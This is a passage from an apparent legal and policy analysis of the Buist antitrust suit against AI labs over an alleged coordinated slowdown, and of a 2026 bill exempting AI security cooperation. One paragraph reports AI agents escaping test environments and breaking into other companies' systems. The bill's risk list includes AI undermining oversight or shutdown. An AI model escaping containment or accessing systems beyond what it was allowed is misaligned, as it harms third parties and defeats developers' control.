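The complaint relies entirely on press reports and public statements by named executives, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, which is unusual for a conspiracy case. The plaintiffs say that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They present Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof that the companies meant to go ahead anyway.

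The plaintiffs want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction. A judge could order the companies not to carry out any agreement to slow development, but could hardly order them to develop AI faster, because each company may legally slow down on its own.

### Was there an agreement?

The plaintiffs can cite a 1939 Supreme Court decision in support. The manager of two Texas cinema chains had sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He asked them to make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films and to keep those films out of double bills. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it. By that reasoning, competitors can reach an agreement by going along with a proposal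 that all of them can see.

But the distributors had done what the letter asked, which would have made little sense for any one of them to do alone. The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after Amodei's essay, too soon to see much change in what the companies released. The statements they quote are also vague. An executive who agrees that AI should slow down has not promised to delay a particular model or to spend less on training. Altman said that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence", which might mean an agreed slowdown or, equally, joint tests or common reporting rules.

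The request for a waiver is also weak evidence, because a company that asks the government for permission may be planning to wait for an answer. If courts treated such requests as proof of guilt, firms would have a reason to stop making them.

The companies can also explain a slowdown without an agreement. Under *Twombly*, similar behavior by competitors is not enough to suggest an agreement if each had its own reasons. By September, several of the labs had had alarming incidents. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models had entered three organizations' working systems during tests, and Gemini had done much the same to three companies. According to a Fortune headline later that month, OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped again. Incidents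 like these might well lead a company to slow down regardless of what its competitors did.

The plaintiffs will answer that the companies had already shown they would not slow down alone. They cite a July statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the pressure was that strong, a simultaneous slowdown by all four companies would be hard to explain without some understanding among them. This is a good argument, but it depends on a slowdown that the plaintiffs have not yet shown.

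Private contacts would matter more than the public statements. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that the plaintiffs say the coordination began months before September. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, for which ChatGPT wrote the text, adds that they allege a working group had existed since July. Such a group could have discussed tests, cyberattacks or incident reports, which are much easier to defend than a slowdown. Lehane confirmed talks involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against SpaceXAI looks weaker. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand emails and meeting notes that would show what the companies discussed. Complying would be expensive for the companies even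 if the notes turned out to be harmless.

### Was anyone harmed?

An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone carries it out, but to win damages, private plaintiffs must prove that the violation cost them money. The subscribers therefore have to show which models they would have had without the agreement, when they would have had them, and how much more those models would have been worth.

Suppose 20 million people each pay $20 a month for a subscription, and an agreement delays every lab's next model by three months. If a jury decides that the older models were worth $2 a month less than the new ones would have been, the loss is $120 million, and treble damages come to $360 million. Both the three months and the $2 would be guesses about products that do not exist. The companies would also point out that subscribers can cancel at any time, but that argument is less persuasive if all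 the leading labs slow down together, because dissatisfied customers would have no better model to switch to.

The injunction is a more realistic aim. US law lets a private plaintiff ask a court to prevent a threatened loss, so the subscribers would not have to show that they had already lost money. They would still have to prove that the companies had agreed.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment the day after the filing. As of early December 2026, there were apparently no public reports of a formal answer from them or a ruling in the case. They are likely to ask the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the statements show a debate about public policy. The protection for lobbying would help them where an executive was calling for new laws, but it would not cover a private understanding to slow down, and a court may admit political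 statements as evidence of a company's intent.

### Anthropic's own delay

On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

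If Anthropic made that decision alone, Section 1 does not apply, even if its subscribers wait six weeks longer for a better model. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could argue that Anthropic was carrying out the September agreement, but the timing alone would not prove it. They would need evidence that Anthropic had relied on its competitors to delay too, or had at least discussed the plan with them. If OpenAI had promised in advance to postpone its own training until January, both companies could face treble damages for the same six-week delay.

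## Proposed antitrust exemptions for AI security cooperation

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representative Bob Latta and eight colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would let AI companies exchange information about certain dangers without breaking antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit their models to reduce those dangers. The 1984 Act does not protect such agreements.

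### The six risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers the potential for any of the following:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
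- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant impact on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, or of anyone else responsible for it, to oversee it or shut it down.
- AI improves its own capabilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access, including distillation, that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above or benefits one of the four countries.

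If three labs built a joint test for biological weapons, that work would clearly fit this list, but work on biased hiring software or false news stories would not. Distillation by an American start-up would count only if it created one of the listed dangers. Distillation by a privately owned Chinese company is a harder case, because the labs would have to link the company to the Chinese government or show that its copy of their model could cause a listed harm.

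The item on self-improvement could cover a lot, since labs already use their models to help build the next ones. An agreement to slow that work would qualify if the companies could prove that the work posed a substantial risk, such as losing control of a model.

### Exchanging information

Companies could exchange information and "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. They would not need to sign a contract or file a notice. An engineer could therefore call another lab about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons. The 1984 Act is poorly suited to such quick, informal contact. The company receiving the information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

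The protection for information exchange does not cover price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The bill is stricter on costs than the 1984 Act, which lets research partners share cost information if their project reasonably requires it. Labs planning a shared chip cluster for safety experiments might need to discuss its cost, and they would have to rely on the 1984 Act to do so.

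### Agreeing to delay

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The companies would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

If the three labs' test showed that one model was dangerously good at designing viruses, they could notify the department in the morning and stop training similar models that afternoon. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the pause. This would be valuable in an emergency, but the department might have no chance to object before the pause began, and the labs could continue it for two years without needing approval.

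The bill's ban on price fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the exchange of information. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes these practices as illegal under the bill in general, but the bill's text does not extend the ban to agreed delays and limits.

The difference may be small for price fixing, since an agreement on prices is not normally a limit on developing or using AI. It could matter more for market division and boycotts. Suppose two labs agree that one will offer its biology model only to drug companies and the other only to universities, so that each can check its customers thoroughly. They have divided the market, but they could describe their agreement as a limit on deployment. Labs that agreed to refuse the same suspicious accounts could make a similar argument.

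The omission may have a good reason. Labs that jointly restrict a dangerous model to a few trusted users are refusing to sell it to everyone else, and a ban on boycotts could forbid that. Congress could still apply the ban on price fixing and market allocation to delays without causing this problem.

### What the companies would have to prove

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to raise it and prove that it applied. They would need to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines that purpose to let only an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes.

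This test is hard to meet because a pause can be profitable. If each of the three labs saves $5 billion by training one model a year instead of two, a plaintiff will argue that saving money was a substantial part of the purpose. The labs would answer that expecting a benefit does not make it their purpose. An email from a finance director who had urged a slowdown for months could decide the case. A lab that was behind its competitors would have a further motive, because a pause might help it catch up.

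Yet the bill, unlike the rule of reason, includes no test of whether the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. Labs that sincerely wanted to reduce a listed risk could pause for a year even if a month would have been enough. A very long pause might be evidence of another motive, but the labs would not lose the exemption for its length alone.

The burden of proof also limits how much the bill would reassure the labs' lawyers. Judges can seldom dismiss a case early when the defence depends on the defendants' motives, so the labs would probably still have to hand over their internal documents.

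The labs would also risk large damages. Suppose a pause costs subscribers $120 million. If the labs prove their defence, they owe nothing. If they fail and the pause is illegal, they owe triple that loss, or $360 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal costs. A 10 percent chance of that outcome means expected damages of $36 million. Congress could reduce this to $12 million by limiting plaintiffs to their actual loss whenever the labs had given notice, as the 1984 Act does for research partners, but the bill contains no such limit.

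### Injunctions and secret notices

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not protect the companies from an injunction if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, whatever their intentions.

For example, three American labs might pause while a Chinese developer with weaker safeguards kept going. An administration that opposed the pause could argue that the pause was making the world more dangerous by letting that developer take the lead. The court would have to predict how AI would develop in several countries, which judges are poorly equipped to do. But the Attorney General could not stop a genuine safety pause merely because it harmed customers too much, so the bill would have courts consider danger instead of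 the usual question of harm to competition.

The public would not see the notice, because the bill exempts it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and allows the government to use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense because an attacker could use a description of a dangerous capability to choose which model to steal. But customers, including start-ups that would have bought access to the delayed model, cannot challenge a pause they do not know about. A short public notice like the one under the 1984 Act could name the companies and the kind of risk without describing the weakness.

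### The bill compared with the 1984 Act

| | 1984 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Joint research, production and standards in any industry | Information exchange and agreed limits to deal with six AI risks |
| Legal effect | Rule of reason | No violation |
| Agreements to develop or sell less | Generally outside the Act | Exempt with prior notice |
| Notice | Optional, within 90 days of signing, to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Required before a delay or limit, to the Justice Department only |
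| Publication | Short notice in the Federal Register | None |
| Main burden of proof | On the plaintiff, to show harm to competition | On the companies, to show good faith and exclusive purpose |
| Damages for a violation | Actual loss for conduct within a valid notice | Treble damages if the exemption does not apply |
| Legal fees | A plaintiff may have to pay for a baseless suit | No special rule |

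The 1984 Act gives research partners modest protection that they can obtain fairly easily, while the bill offers full protection that companies might lose at trial. Labs could use both by registering their joint test under the 1984 Act and relying on the bill if they later agreed to stop work because of the results.

Like the 1984 Act, the bill would protect companies against both state and federal antitrust claims, because it borrows its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 cybersecurity law. The bill would not affect Article 101, so labs that paused models they sell in Europe would still have to satisfy the European Commission.

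### The attempt to use the defence bill

Latta first tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so members often add proposals to it that might otherwise wait in committee.

The June 18 text that Latta offered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected exchanges of information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, whereas the July bill expressly protects the agreement to delay. The June text also required notice to both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and either agency could seek an injunction if it determined that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped the commission's role and that ground for an injunction, which gives the companies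 more freedom and weakens the government's power to intervene. But it is narrower on self-improving AI, which must create a "substantial" risk instead of a "reasonable" one.

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Latta introduced the exemption as a separate bill the next day, which suggests that the House had not adopted the amendment. Senators had meanwhile secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By September Gold described this as happening before later negotiations, so the Senate exemption may not have survived them.

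The defence bill met opposition over the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July, as Lee reported, and most House Democrats voted against the House version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The trade association ASA had predicted in *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the two chambers would not vote on a compromise until after the November elections.

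As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently passed neither the defence bill nor the separate exemption. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the exemption's last House action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Latta introduced it. If Congress does not pass the exemption before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

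### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The government can already protect some agreements between competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president sponsor "voluntary agreements" among companies to help meet a threat to national defence. Unlike much of the Act, Section 708 does not expire.

The president, or an official acting for the president, must find that a threat exists and invite companies to work out an agreement. Federal officials supervise the meetings and keep records. The Attorney General must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

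Companies that prove they followed the agreement's terms have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, unless the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

Shipping companies have used such agreements to make tankers available to the military. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed one on making and distributing medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The agreement let makers of protective equipment work with competitors to decide where scarce supplies should go.

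An AI agreement might qualify under the Act, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials could invite the labs to agree on how to counter distillation, or how long to withhold a model that can hack into power stations. An agreement to slow AI development generally would be harder to connect to national defence.

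This route protects customers much better than the 2026 bill does, because the Attorney General has to consider less harmful alternatives before the agreement takes effect. But an agreement could take months to prepare, and the labs could not start the process without a willing president. The Trump administration might sponsor an agreement on distillation, which it had promised to help companies fight, but it was much less likely to sponsor a slowdown.

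### The supporters' case

Supporters of the bill first cite distillation. Schiff's office says that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. Companies could spot such a campaign more easily by comparing evidence. Just Security cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of useful information to share: account details, traffic sources, patterns of behaviour, and coded fingerprints of prompts.

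The argument for protecting delays is that some security measures fail unless every leading lab adopts them. If one lab gives a dangerous model only to trusted users but a competitor sells a similar model to everyone, a foreign developer can distil the competitor's. Just Security also discusses a recent executive order that asks labs to voluntarily give officials access to new models for 30 days before release. Suppose three labs think 90 days would be safer. Any lab that waits alone falls two months behind, but if all three agree to wait, they may have restricted output illegally.

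A delay like this might benefit the public, but that does not show that companies should set its length on their own. The government could instead require all labs to wait 90 days. The bill would be most useful if officials wanted the longer review but could not get Congress to require it, or if a danger appeared before anyone had written a rule.

The bill's supporters include Google, several technology trade groups, and organizations that campaign on AI policy. Google has a direct interest in the bill because it is a Frontier Model Forum member and a defendant in *Buist*. In statements published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Google's John Connell welcomed "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and for work on standards and benchmarks. Denise Anderson, who runs an organization through which health companies share security information, argued that removing antitrust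 barriers would also protect hospitals and patients. The Law Reform Institute, through which the earlier Just Security proposal was developed, also backs the bill.

### The suspicion of self-interest

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusted AI companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption because he thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", Godoy reported.

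The combination matters because each request limits a different source of competition. If the leading labs agree to slow down but newcomers can enter freely, a start-up may overtake them. If regulation keeps start-ups out but the leading labs still compete, customers continue to get better models. With both an exemption and high regulatory barriers, the leading labs could slow down with little fear of losing customers.

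Ferguson was responding to Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown and did not discuss the July bill. The bill creates no new regulation, and small developers could use it too. But it would protect agreements among the largest labs even if other laws made it harder to compete with those labs, and it does not require the Justice Department to consider those laws. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to agreed delays than to warnings about jailbreaks, which do not keep anyone out of the market.

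Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not oppose safety talks among the labs and propose their own structure for them to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their position implies that the labs can hold these talks without immunity, and the labs' existing cooperation gives it some support. It is less convincing for an agreed pause, where a company has good reason to fear a lawsuit however well it organizes the discussions.

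### Guidance or an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted in November preferred agency guidance to a statute. One argued that Congress was unlikely to write a coherent exemption that suited every situation. Another worried that a statute would become outdated as the technology changed, or reflect short-term politics, whereas the agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A minority view was that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope".

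The Chamber published only a handful of anonymous answers, so they are more useful for understanding the arguments than for judging opinion in the profession. But the experts' doubts about exemptions deserve weight, particularly since the July bill leaves open important questions about market division and the length of a pause.

Guidance is easy to revise, but that also makes it harder to rely on. After the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines, a lab planning a five-year project may not trust advice that the next administration can cancel.

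Guidance also does not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs and state attorneys general from suing. The same is true of a business review letter, although ProMarket published an argument that such letters would provide useful guardrails for AI coalitions.

How much the labs need an exemption depends on what they want to do. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks is probably lawful already, so guidance could remove most of the fear of doing it. According to Just Security, groups with different views of regulation, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, have asked the antitrust agencies for guidance on AI security.

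An agreed pause is different because the law may forbid it. The agencies could promise not to challenge one, but they could not change the per se rule or overrule the 1978 decision on engineers, and subscribers could still sue. The Chamber's question was about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities, so the experts were recommending guidance for the kind of cooperation where it would protect companies least. That may be an advantage for people who distrust such agreements, because guidance would help the labs exchange warnings but leave them open to lawsuits if they agreed to stop competing.
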